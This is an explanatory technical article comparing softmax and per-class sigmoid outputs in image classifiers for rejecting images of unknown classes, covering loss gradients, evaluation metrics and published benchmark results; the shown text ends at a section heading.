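# Sigmoid and softmax outputs in image classifiers: accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown images

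## Naming known images and refusing unknown ones

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers end in a *softmax*, a function that gives the classes probabilities that add up to 1. Others use a *sigmoid* function for each class, which computes that class's probability separately, so every class can have a low probability at once. The difference matters when an image belongs to no class on the list. A good system rejects such an image while still classifying those that do belong to a listed class. Researchers call this problem open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection.

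### From image to answer

The earlier layers of the network turn the image into a feature vector h, a list of numbers that summarises the picture's content. The last layer holds a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each of the K classes, and computes one raw score per class, the *logit*:

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. This step cannot reject an image, because some logit is always the largest, even when the image is only static.

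To refuse unknown images, the system computes a confidence score from the outputs and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system names a class; otherwise it rejects the image and perhaps passes it to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest such score, the largest softmax output, called the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). It is still the usual baseline, though other scores are computed directly from the logits.

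Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, tested a classifier for hospital emergency departments in South Korea. It labels photographs of skin as hives, shingles or cellulitis (a bacterial infection), using a softmax over those three classes. It correctly labeled 96 of 100 photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training data, but all 100 patients had one of the three conditions. Because the classifier has no other classes, it would mislabel a patient with contact dermatitis or a drug rash as having one of these three.

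Lee and colleagues also tried rejecting every image with a maximum probability below 0.80. This threshold kept 94 of the 100 images and rejected two of the four errors. One of the other two errors had a recorded probability of 1.00, so no threshold they tried could reject it. The test contained no diseases that the classifier hadn't been trained on, so nobody knows yet how the threshold would do on them.

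An older skin-cancer competition included images from categories that were absent from the training data. Combalia (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, reported that the 25 best entries labelled 47.1% of these images as malignant, which would lead to many needless biopsies in a clinic.

### The two outputs and their losses

The softmax output for class k is

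p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

and the K values always add up to 1. The sigmoid output for class k is

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

and it depends on z_k alone. Take three classes with logits 2, −1 and −3. The softmax gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 (rounded). The sigmoids give 0.88, 0.27 and 0.05, which add up to 1.20, and nothing is wrong with that, since each number is the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. The first class wins either way.

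Each output has its customary training loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Write y for the true class. *Cross-entropy* (CE), the loss for a softmax, is

CE = −log p_y

It mentions only the true class, but the other logits enter through the denominator of p_y. *Binary cross-entropy* (BCE), the loss for sigmoids, adds up one yes-or-no loss per class:

BCE = −log s_y − (sum of log(1 − s_k) over every class k other than y)

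If the first class in the example is the true one, CE is 0.05 and BCE is 0.49. Most of the BCE comes from the second class, whose sigmoid output of 0.27 should be near zero. The two losses are on different scales, so the higher BCE does not mean a worse model.

Researchers also call the sigmoid design a one-vs-all or multi-label output. The second name can mislead, because in an ordinary multi-label task one photograph may carry several labels, such as beach, dog and sunset. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, use "multi-label" only for the form of the output. Each of their images of known classes still has exactly one label, and the classifier names at most one class.

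### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An image can differ from the training data in two ways, for which *COOkeD* (2025) gives the standard terms. In *semantic shift*, the image shows a class that was absent from training. In *covariate shift*, the class is known but the lighting, style or image quality has changed. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) gives the example of an animal classifier that was trained on daylight photographs and then receives infrared pictures taken at night. The classifier should still name a known species, even though it looks very different in infrared. It should reject a species missing from its list, because none of its labels would be correct.

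Papers have used "out-of-distribution" (OOD) both for images of classes the model never trained on and for images of known classes that look different from the training images (covariate shift). According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the first work to bring covariate shift into OOD detection counted all covariate-shifted images as OOD, while later benchmarks counted them all as *in-distribution* (ID). Most papers now follow the later usage. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, explains that a blurry dog is still a dog. Under this usage, an image is OOD only if the model never trained on its class, regardless of image quality.

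Confidence scores separate known from unknown classes less well when some of the known images are distorted or restyled. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using unknown classes that are hard to tell from the known ones. A random known image got a higher MSP than a random unknown one 76% of the time when the known images were ordinary, but only 61% of the time when distorted and restyled images of the same known classes were added. So a threshold that refuses unknown classes will also refuse many images of known classes taken in bad weather or bad light.

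Researchers further divide unknown images into *near OOD*, which resemble the training classes, and *far OOD*, which do not, but they draw the line differently. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD images differ from the training images only in class, while far-OOD images also look markedly different. Zhang and colleagues sorted by content for their small datasets, but ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so there they sorted by how well existing detectors did. Near OOD is therefore harder almost by definition on ImageNet, but not necessarily on the small datasets. For MSP on a classifier with 100 classes, far OOD was slightly harder, since a known image outscored a near-OOD image 80% of the time and a far-OOD image 78% of the time.

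### The datasets

Nearly every test uses the same few public image datasets. Whether a dataset counts as known or unknown depends on what the classifier was trained on, so CIFAR-100 supplies the known classes in some studies and the unknown ones in others.

- **CIFAR-10**: 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.
- **CIFAR-100**: the same number of images in 100 other classes. Both CIFAR sets come from one larger collection and look alike, which makes CIFAR-100 near OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier.
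- **SVHN**: house numbers photographed from the street, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes; far OOD for CIFAR-10.
- **ImageNet**: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- **ImageNet-O**: classes that are missing from ImageNet but resemble some that are in it. Li and Shelhamer cite garlic bread, which resembles ImageNet's hot dog.
- **Textures**: surfaces such as cracked mud or porous sponge, with no object in view; far OOD for ImageNet.
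- **The "-C" versions** (CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and so on): the same images under 15 types of artificial corruption, Gaussian noise among them, each at five levels of severity.

The last entry can be used to test both shifts together. Li and Shelhamer mix CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C at the highest severity, so known and unknown images are equally degraded and only an image's class determines whether the classifier should name it or refuse it.

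### Four measures

*ID accuracy* is the share of images from known classes that the classifier labels correctly. It does not account for refusals unless a study applies a threshold first.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots accepted ID images against accepted OOD images as the threshold moves. AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, and the proportion of unknown images in the test does not affect it. That proportion does affect plain accuracy at telling known from unknown, so a detector that always guesses the more common kind can score highly, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) objects that AUROC covers only the split into known and unknown, so a classifier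 could mislabel every known image and still get a perfect AUROC.

*FPR95* is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it this way. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD images as the "positive" class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of OOD images. This swap doesn't change AUROC but can change FPR95 considerably, so FPR95 figures based on different definitions are not comparable.

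The open-set classification rate (*OSCR*) accounts for labeling as well as rejection. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced it as a curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of ID images that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of OOD images that it accepts. At the lowest threshold, where the system accepts everything, the curve's height is the ID accuracy.

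Papers often report only the area under this curve and call that OSCR as well. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves that this area equals the probability that, for a random pair of one ID and one OOD image, the ID image is classified correctly *and* has the higher score. OSCR therefore can't exceed ID accuracy or AUROC, which is a useful check on any table of results.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two models, A and B, each classify ten images, five from known classes and five from unknown ones. Each model's score for an image is its confidence in its top class.

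| Image | A: label | A: score | B: label | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1 | right | 0.95 | right | 0.95 |
| Known 2 | right | 0.90 | wrong | 0.90 |
| Known 3 | right | 0.80 | right | 0.80 |
| Known 4 | right | 0.60 | right | 0.70 |
| Known 5 | wrong | 0.40 | wrong | 0.60 |
| Unknown 1 | – | 0.92 | – | 0.75 |
| Unknown 2 | – | 0.70 | – | 0.65 |
| Unknown 3 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.40 |
| Unknown 4 | – | 0.30 | – | 0.30 |
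| Unknown 5 | – | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |

Start with model A. It labels four of the five known images correctly, so its ID accuracy is 80%.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one known and one unknown image, in which the known image scores higher. Five known and five unknown images make 25 pairs. Known 1 outscores all five unknown images, Known 2 and Known 3 outscore four each, Known 4 outscores three, and Known 5 outscores two. The total is 18 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.72.

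For OSCR, drop the pairs that involve Known 5, because its label is wrong. That leaves 16 of 25, or 0.64.

For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of five images means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.40. Three of the five unknown images reach it, so FPR95 is 60%. (With the roles swapped, the threshold must sit above 0.92 to catch every unknown image. It then refuses four of the five known ones, and "FPR95" is 80% for the same model.)

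The same counts for model B complete the comparison:

| | ID accuracy (higher is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | FPR95 (lower is better) | OSCR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.72 | 60% | 0.64 |
| Model B | 60% | 0.88 | 40% | 0.56 |

Model B separates known from unknown images better on both AUROC and FPR95, but its OSCR is lower because it mislabels Known 2. That image scores higher than every unknown image, so mislabeling it loses five pairs. Reporting only AUROC and FPR95 would make B look like an improvement with no drawback.

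OSCR does not settle the choice between models A and B either. If the system must reject every unknown image, model A needs a threshold above 0.92 and correctly names one known image in five, while model B needs a threshold above 0.75 and correctly names two in five. If the system may accept two unknown images in five, A correctly names four known images in five and B names three. *GHOST* (2025) criticizes both AUROC and the area under the OSCR curve for combining all possible thresholds, when a working system uses only one.

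Raising A's threshold from 0.40 to 0.75 makes it refuse four unknown images instead of two, but it then correctly names only three known images instead of four. A's entries in the second table stay the same because the threshold does not affect the labels or the ranking. Lowering the threshold again lets A correctly name the fourth known image, but no threshold can correct B's label for Known 2.

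Changing only the threshold can greatly affect accuracy on known images. Li and Shelhamer ran Tent, a method that updates a classifier on the unlabelled images it meets during use, on the mixture of CIFAR-10-C and SVHN-C. At the threshold that was best for known images, the classifier named 85.3% of them correctly. At the threshold with the best average over known and unknown images, it named 70.2% of known images correctly and refused 59.8% of unknown ones. The classifier's labels are the same at both thresholds, so the 15-point drop comes from refusing known images that it had labelled correctly.

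## Why softmax confidence is shared among the known classes

A softmax output depends only on the differences between the logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / (exp(z_1 + c) + … + exp(z_K + c)) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives one image the logits 8, 2 and 1, and another the logits −2, −8 and −9, each ten lower.

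| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1: logit | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Image 1: softmax | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Image 2: logit | −2 | −8 | −9 |
| Image 2: softmax | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Image 2: sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

The three logits of Image 2 indicate that no class fits when each is read as a separate yes-or-no answer. Cat has the highest sigmoid output, at only 0.12, but its softmax output is 0.997, the same as for Image 1.

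The common deep-learning libraries use this property. The exponential of a logit above about 88 is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the libraries first subtract the largest logit from every logit, as *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains. After this subtraction, both images in the table have logits of 0, −6 and −7.

### Probability given a known class

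The probability that an image x shows class k is a product:

P(class k | x) = P(known | x) × P(class k | x, known)

P(known | x) is the probability that image x belongs to any class on the list. The softmax estimates only P(class k | x, known), the probability of class k given that some known class is right. Every training image belongs to a known class, so the network has no examples from which to learn P(known | x). If an image has a 2% chance of showing a known class, and a 99% chance of being a cat if it does, a perfect softmax gives cat 0.99, although the actual probability of a cat is about 0.02.

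Jang and Kim (2021), in *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition*, describe the softmax as a measure of how likely one known class is relative to the others. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, call this a closed-world assumption and blame it for confident labels on unknown images. They prefer sigmoids because these can indicate that an image belongs to none of the known classes.

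The K softmax outputs add up to 1, so the largest can't fall below 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. If every unknown image made all K outputs equal, a threshold just above 1/K would reject them all. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, describe equal outputs as the ideal response to a new kind of image, but add that real networks do not produce them.

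### What a low maximum means

The maximum can also be low because an image shows two known classes. Suppose the same classifier receives two more images. One shows a cat and a dog side by side and gets the logits 5, 5 and −4. The other shows a teapot, which activates none of the learned features strongly, and gets 0.7, 0 and 0. The softmax outputs are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.00 for the pets, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for the teapot. MSP is 0.50 for both, so any threshold that rejects the teapot also rejects the pets.

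A score that uses all the probabilities can separate these two images. For example, entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, is higher for the teapot. But a photograph of a fox might have features halfway between those of a cat and a dog, and then all its probabilities would match those of the pet image.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about *which* known class is right differs from uncertainty about *whether* any is. Logit-based scores conflate the two, so an image that is ambiguous between known classes can be mistaken for an unknown one. The opposite error also occurs. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has the features that separate trucks from cars.

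This objection also applies to sigmoid outputs, since they use the same features. The first example, with the logits −2, −8 and −9, applies only to softmax, and it matters only if softmax-trained networks produce such logits.

### The gradient that sums to zero

The softmax discards only the average of an image's K logits, here called the image's *common level*. The differences between the logits can be recovered from the probabilities, because log(p_j / p_k) = z_j − z_k.

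Training works by computing the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the network, and then moving each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a true class y, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. The term −z_y adds −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. So if y_k stands for 1 when k is the true class and 0 otherwise,

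∂CE/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

The p_k and the y_k each sum to 1, so the gradient sums to zero over the classes. For the logits 2, −1 and −3 used earlier, with the first class true, the gradient is −0.0535, 0.0471 and 0.0064. A training step raises the first logit by as much as it lowers the other two combined.

Changing the loss doesn't help as long as the softmax stays. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves that the gradient with respect to the logits sums to zero for any loss that depends on them only through the softmax. The softmax is shift-invariant, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves such a loss unchanged. The sum of the gradient is the loss's rate of change under that shift, so it must be zero.

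Since z_k = w_k·h + b_k, the gradient for the weight vector w_k is (p_k − y_k)h, and these gradients also add up to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the sum w_1 + … + w_K at its random initial value, and the sum of the offsets b_k doesn't change either. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this also holds with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones. Under a squared-error loss, by contrast, the average of the class weight vectors decays to zero, according to *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021).

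An image's common level is the average class vector multiplied by the image's features h, plus the average offset. It can differ between images because h differs, but the loss does not favor a high or low common level for any image, so these differences are a by-product of training.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes most of what remains of the sum of the class vectors. The cross-entropy gradient doesn't replace this loss because it changes only the differences between the vectors. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that the sum stays constant without weight decay and vanishes at the optimum with it. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the sum by 0.99995, leaving about 8% of it after 50,000 steps.

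*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examined the last layers of several trained image classifiers. The offsets were small, the class vectors had similar lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two was close to −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. Vectors with equal lengths and exactly this cosine add up to zero. If each has length r, the squared length of their sum is K·r² from the vectors themselves minus K(K−1)·r²/(K−1) from the pairs, which is zero. The fit was looser with many classes, because related ones, such as dog breeds, had vectors pointing in somewhat similar directions.

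### How much the softmax hides in practice

If the class vectors and the offsets each sum to zero, the logits of every image also sum to zero. Such a network could not produce the logits 8, 2 and 1, which sum to 11, or −2, −8 and −9, which sum to −19. The only logits it could produce with the same differences are 4.33, −1.67 and −2.67. The softmax then discards the sum of the logits, which is zero for every image, so the normalisation hides far less than the worked example suggests.

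Real networks only approximate this. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the average logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier on known images and on four sets of unknown ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Images | Largest logit | Mean of the other nine | Common level | Largest minus mean of others |
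|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known) | 9.02 | −0.12 | 0.79 | 9.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 7.29 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.19 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 6.62 |
| Textures | 5.54 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 4.69 |
| SVHN | 5.51 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 4.67 |

The common level differs by only about half a unit between the known images and any set of unknown images, compared with ten units in the worked example. It is also slightly higher for unknown images, although the standard argument holds only if it is much lower. The gap between the largest logit and the rest changes most. It is half as large for house numbers as for known images, and the softmax preserves that gap.

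Liang and colleagues argue that the softmax loses useful information about the size of the logits. They give two sets of logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.70. Adding 0.42 to each logit in the first set gives (0.98, −0.56, −0.56), so most of the difference between the two sets is a change in the level shared by all three logits. The arithmetic is correct, but the example is weak evidence about networks in which that level barely varies.

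*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019), however, reports that a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a higher average logit for correctly classified digits than for any other set of images tested. The softmax removed information that would have helped to separate these digits from the other images. This result is consistent with the zero-sum gradient, which keeps the sum of the class vectors at its initial value. That value need not be zero, and some training methods change the sum.

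### Training methods that move the common level

The most common of these methods is Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, based on the recent gradients for that weight. The steps need not sum to zero, even though the gradients still do. In the simplest version of Adam, the direction of each step depends on the sign of the gradient, and all steps are the same size. The gradients −0.0535, 0.0471 and 0.0064 from the earlier example then move the first offset up by one step and the other two down by one step each, so the sum of the three offsets falls by one step.

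The size of this shift in image classifiers is unclear, because the best measurements come from language models, where the "classes" are the words or word fragments that may come next. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained small language models with ordinary Adam and found that the average class vector was 63% to 82% as long as a typical class vector. With a modified Adam that uses the same step sizes for every class, the figure was 1% to 3%. They attribute the shift to word frequency, because Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare words. Common image datasets have about the same number of images per class, so this cause should be much weaker there.

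Rounding errors can also stop the gradients from summing to zero. Once the true class's logit exceeds the others by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1 and its gradient to exactly 0. The gradients for the wrong classes remain slightly positive, so every step lowers the logits' common level. Barron and colleagues calculate that in the 16-bit format bfloat16, this begins at a margin of only 5.5, or a probability of 0.996. They published replacement code that restores the zero sum.

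Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, followed the effect in networks trained for a very long time with Adam and no weight decay, including CIFAR-10 classifiers. The average class vector came to point away from the average feature vector, and both grew rapidly until even the logits of the correct class were deeply negative. Softmax-trained networks can therefore produce logits like −2, −8 and −9, but here they did so for images they had learned perfectly. A low common level in such a network doesn't indicate an unknown class, and it could make any score that includes it unreliable, such as the largest raw logit.

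### Misleading values, useful ranking

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) separates known from unknown images reasonably well, as expected if the normalisation discards little information. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 and tested it on three image classifiers. The unknown images included scene photographs from the SUN dataset, letters in various typefaces (notMNIST), and random noise.

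| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC | Mean MSP on unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The values in the last column are badly wrong as probabilities. The digit classifier assigned an average probability of 91% to its predicted digit when the image was pure noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such values to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. For example, in the CIFAR-10 table above, the average logits for house numbers are 5.51 for one class and 0.84 for each of the other nine, which give an MSP of 0.92. The average logits for known images give 0.999.

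A threshold can separate known from unknown images if the known ones usually score higher, because rejection depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 on noise because it was usually more confident about real digits.

These early tests were fairly easy because scenes, letters and noise look quite unlike the training images. On the harder ImageNet test by Zhang and colleagues, MSP had an AUROC of only 0.76. Even so, Li and colleagues describe MSP as still highly competitive with more elaborate scores, although they reject the whole approach on principle.

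### Why the ranking works

Pearce and colleagues found two reasons why softmax confidence detects unknown images much better than guessing, even though it has no representation of "unknown".

An even spread of the class vectors helps maximum softmax probability (MSP) reject unknown images. Training gathers the features of each known class into a cluster in the direction of its class vector, far from the boundaries between classes. MSP rejects an image whose features lie closer to a boundary than those of nearly all known images, and an even spread makes this rejection region as large as possible. To test this, Pearce and colleagues fixed the class vectors of a small network in various arrangements and trained its other weights on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every arrangement, but the network separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the vectors were evenly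 spread or learned in training.

The other cause is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its layers learn to detect whatever distinguishes the known classes, and an unknown image usually contains less of that, or contains it in unfamiliar combinations. The feature vector h is then shorter, or matches no class vector closely. Assuming evenly spread class vectors of length 1, and features equally far from every class except the best match, Pearce and colleagues derive

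MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−‖h‖·(1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ is its angle to the nearest class vector. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.95, MSP is 0.9998. If the length falls to 5 and the cosine to 0.6, it is 0.80.

They also tested the filter by training a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and feeding it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all contained shapes that resembled digits. This filtering needs rich inputs and several layers. In the two-dimensional diagrams that often illustrate the failure of the softmax, confidence keeps rising with distance from the training data, but pixel values have fixed limits, so ordinary images cannot be arbitrarily far from that data.

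Pearce and colleagues then estimated what causes the remaining errors. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unknown images. The average AUROC was 0.877 for MSP and 0.884 for entropy. A third score, which did not use the class outputs but measured how unusual the feature vector was compared with those of the training images, reached 0.926.

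They attribute the difference of 0.042 between entropy and this third score to two faults of softmax confidence. Some unknown images fall in regions of high confidence, and some known images are ambiguous between classes. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to *feature overlap*, where the network gives known and unknown images nearly the same features. This division assumes that the third score extracts all the information in the features, so the true share of feature overlap may be smaller.

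Feature overlap should matter more when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

No output layer, softmax or sigmoid, can separate two images that reach it with the same features. Pearce and colleagues found far less overlap between the features of known and unknown images in networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on a smaller dataset, such as flowers or pets. When the unknown images came from unrelated datasets, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) alone averaged an AUROC of 0.990 in these networks.

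## What separate sigmoid outputs change and what they leave unchanged

Sigmoid outputs depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. In the earlier example of cats, dogs and trucks, the logits 8, 2, 1 and −2, −8, −9 had the same softmax outputs, but their sigmoid outputs for cat are 0.9997 and 0.12. A system that names the highest-scoring class only if its sigmoid output reaches 0.5 would label the first image a cat and reject the second.

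However, the first set of logits suits a softmax much better than sigmoids. Its sigmoid outputs for dog and truck are 0.88 and 0.73, which would be large errors if the image shows only a cat. The table gives both losses for each set of logits, assuming that cat is the true class. The last row keeps the same differences between the logits but shifts them all by the constant that minimizes BCE.

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Sigmoid outputs | CE | BCE |
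|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.9997, 0.88, 0.73 | 0.003 | 3.44 |
| −2, −8, −9 | 0.12, 0.0003, 0.0001 | 0.003 | 2.13 |
| 2.83, −3.17, −4.17 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.11 |

CE is the same in every row. BCE is lowest when the first set of logits moves down by 5.17 or the second moves up by 4.83. Training with BCE therefore sets a definite common level for the logits of known images. Training with CE doesn't, so sigmoids attached to an already trained softmax network don't give meaningful probabilities.

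### A fixed boundary at zero

Written in terms of the logits, the loss for an image of class y is

BCE = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + (sum of log(1 + exp(z_k)) over every class k other than y)

The derivative of the first term is −exp(−z_y) / (1 + exp(−z_y)), which equals s_y − 1. The derivative of each other term is exp(z_k) / (1 + exp(z_k)), which equals s_k. With y_k again standing for 1 when k is the true class and 0 otherwise,

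∂BCE/∂z_k = s_k − y_k

The CE gradient has the same form, with p_k in place of s_k. Softmax outputs always sum to 1, so the CE gradient sums to zero over the classes, while the BCE gradient sums to s_1 + … + s_K − 1, which need not be zero. Training pushes the common level down when an image's sigmoid outputs sum to more than 1 and up when they sum to less. In the table, the BCE gradient sums to 1.61 in the first row, −0.88 in the second and zero in the third.

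Jang and Kim point out that a softmax network can bring the outputs of the wrong classes close to zero just by raising the logit of the right class, and the gradients for the wrong classes then almost vanish. In the first row, the CE gradient for dog is only 0.002, although the dog logit is 2. The BCE gradient for dog is 0.88, and it becomes small only once the dog logit is well below zero.

The softmax can also take the form of a sigmoid with a moving boundary:

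p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_k − L_k)))

where L_k is the log of the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j other than k. The softmax output for class k passes 0.5 when z_k passes L_k, and L_k moves with the other logits. For cat, it is 2.31 in the first row and −7.69 in the second, and the cat logit is 5.69 above it both times. A sigmoid output passes 0.5 when z_k passes zero, whatever the other logits are.

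BCE training pushes the true class's logit above a fixed boundary of zero and all other logits below it. A logit on the wrong side of zero adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. So if the BCE of an image is below 0.69, the true class must have a positive logit and every other class a negative one.

### One "yes" for every K − 1 "no"s

Each training image is a positive example for one sigmoid and a negative example for the K − 1 others. With 1,000 equally common classes, every sigmoid receives 999 negatives for each positive. This imbalance causes trouble at the start of training. The weights are then small and the offsets b_k (biases) are usually zero, so all logits are near zero and all sigmoid outputs are near 0.5. The BCE of one image is therefore about 1,000 × log 2, or 693. The gradient is about −0.5 for the logit of the true class and +0.5 for each of the 999 others, so the first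 steps mostly push every logit down.

*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to start every offset at

b_k = −log(K − 1)

The offsets start at about −2.2 for ten classes and −6.9 for 1,000. With K classes, each sigmoid output then starts at 1/K, the share of images in its class, so the outputs initially add up to 1, as in a new softmax network. With 1,000 classes, this reduces the initial loss from 693 to 7.9. The paper also exempts the offsets from weight decay, which would pull them back towards zero.

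The starting offset can affect accuracy substantially. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) tested it on a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The model trained on batches of about 8,000 pairs, so each picture had one right caption and thousands of wrong ones. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the model reached 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a starting offset of −10 and 61.7% with an offset of zero. When the logits started on a smaller scale, accuracy was 61.0% with −10 and 53.7% with zero.

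In tests on bird photographs, *Rediscovering BCE Loss for Uniform Classification* (2024) found BCE more sensitive than softmax losses to the initial offsets. With one version of BCE, several initial offsets caused numerical overflow and training failed. A poor result for sigmoid outputs may therefore reflect a poor initial offset.

Changing the starting offset corrects the imbalance without changing the loss. Multiplying the loss for the true class by K − 1 would also correct the imbalance, but it would distort the probabilities. With ten classes, a class with a true probability of 0.1 would then have an ideal sigmoid output of 0.5.

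### From one-vs-all classification to rejection

Neural networks had separate outputs before the softmax became standard. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun (1990) treated this as a defect because the outputs of a typical network did not add up to 1, as probabilities should. In *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, Richard and Lippmann (1991) presented the softmax as a replacement for the "usual" sigmoids in the output layer.

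Outside neural networks, researchers built classifiers for many classes by training one yes-or-no classifier per class, and many papers argued for more complicated schemes. Rifkin and Klautau reviewed those papers and ran controlled experiments for *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification* (2004). They concluded that the simple scheme was as accurate on known classes as any other, provided that the yes-or-no classifiers were well tuned.

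*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) used sigmoid outputs to reject documents on unknown topics. Its network rejects a document if every output is below a threshold, and otherwise assigns the class with the highest output. Shu, Xu and Liu trained the network on some of the topics in a collection, tested it on all of them, and compared it with OpenMax, which adds rejection to a network trained with a softmax. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the known topics and the "rejected" category. The sigmoid network used a threshold of 0.5 for every class.

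| Documents | Share of topics known | OpenMax | Sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 |
| 20 newsgroups | 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 |
| 20 newsgroups | 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 |
| 50 kinds of product review | 25% | 41.6 | 51.1 |
| 50 kinds of product review | 50% | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| 50 kinds of product review | 75% | 64.2 | 66.2 |

These gains can't be credited to the sigmoids alone, because Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax at its default settings and did not test an ordinary softmax network with a threshold. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) reports that the method also works well on images, where it beats OpenMax.

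Shu and colleagues attribute the result to the "rest" in one-vs-rest, which they say gives each sigmoid a reasonable representation of all other classes, including those absent from training. The training loss does not support this explanation, because its ideal outputs are the same as those of the softmax.

### The same ideal outputs as the softmax

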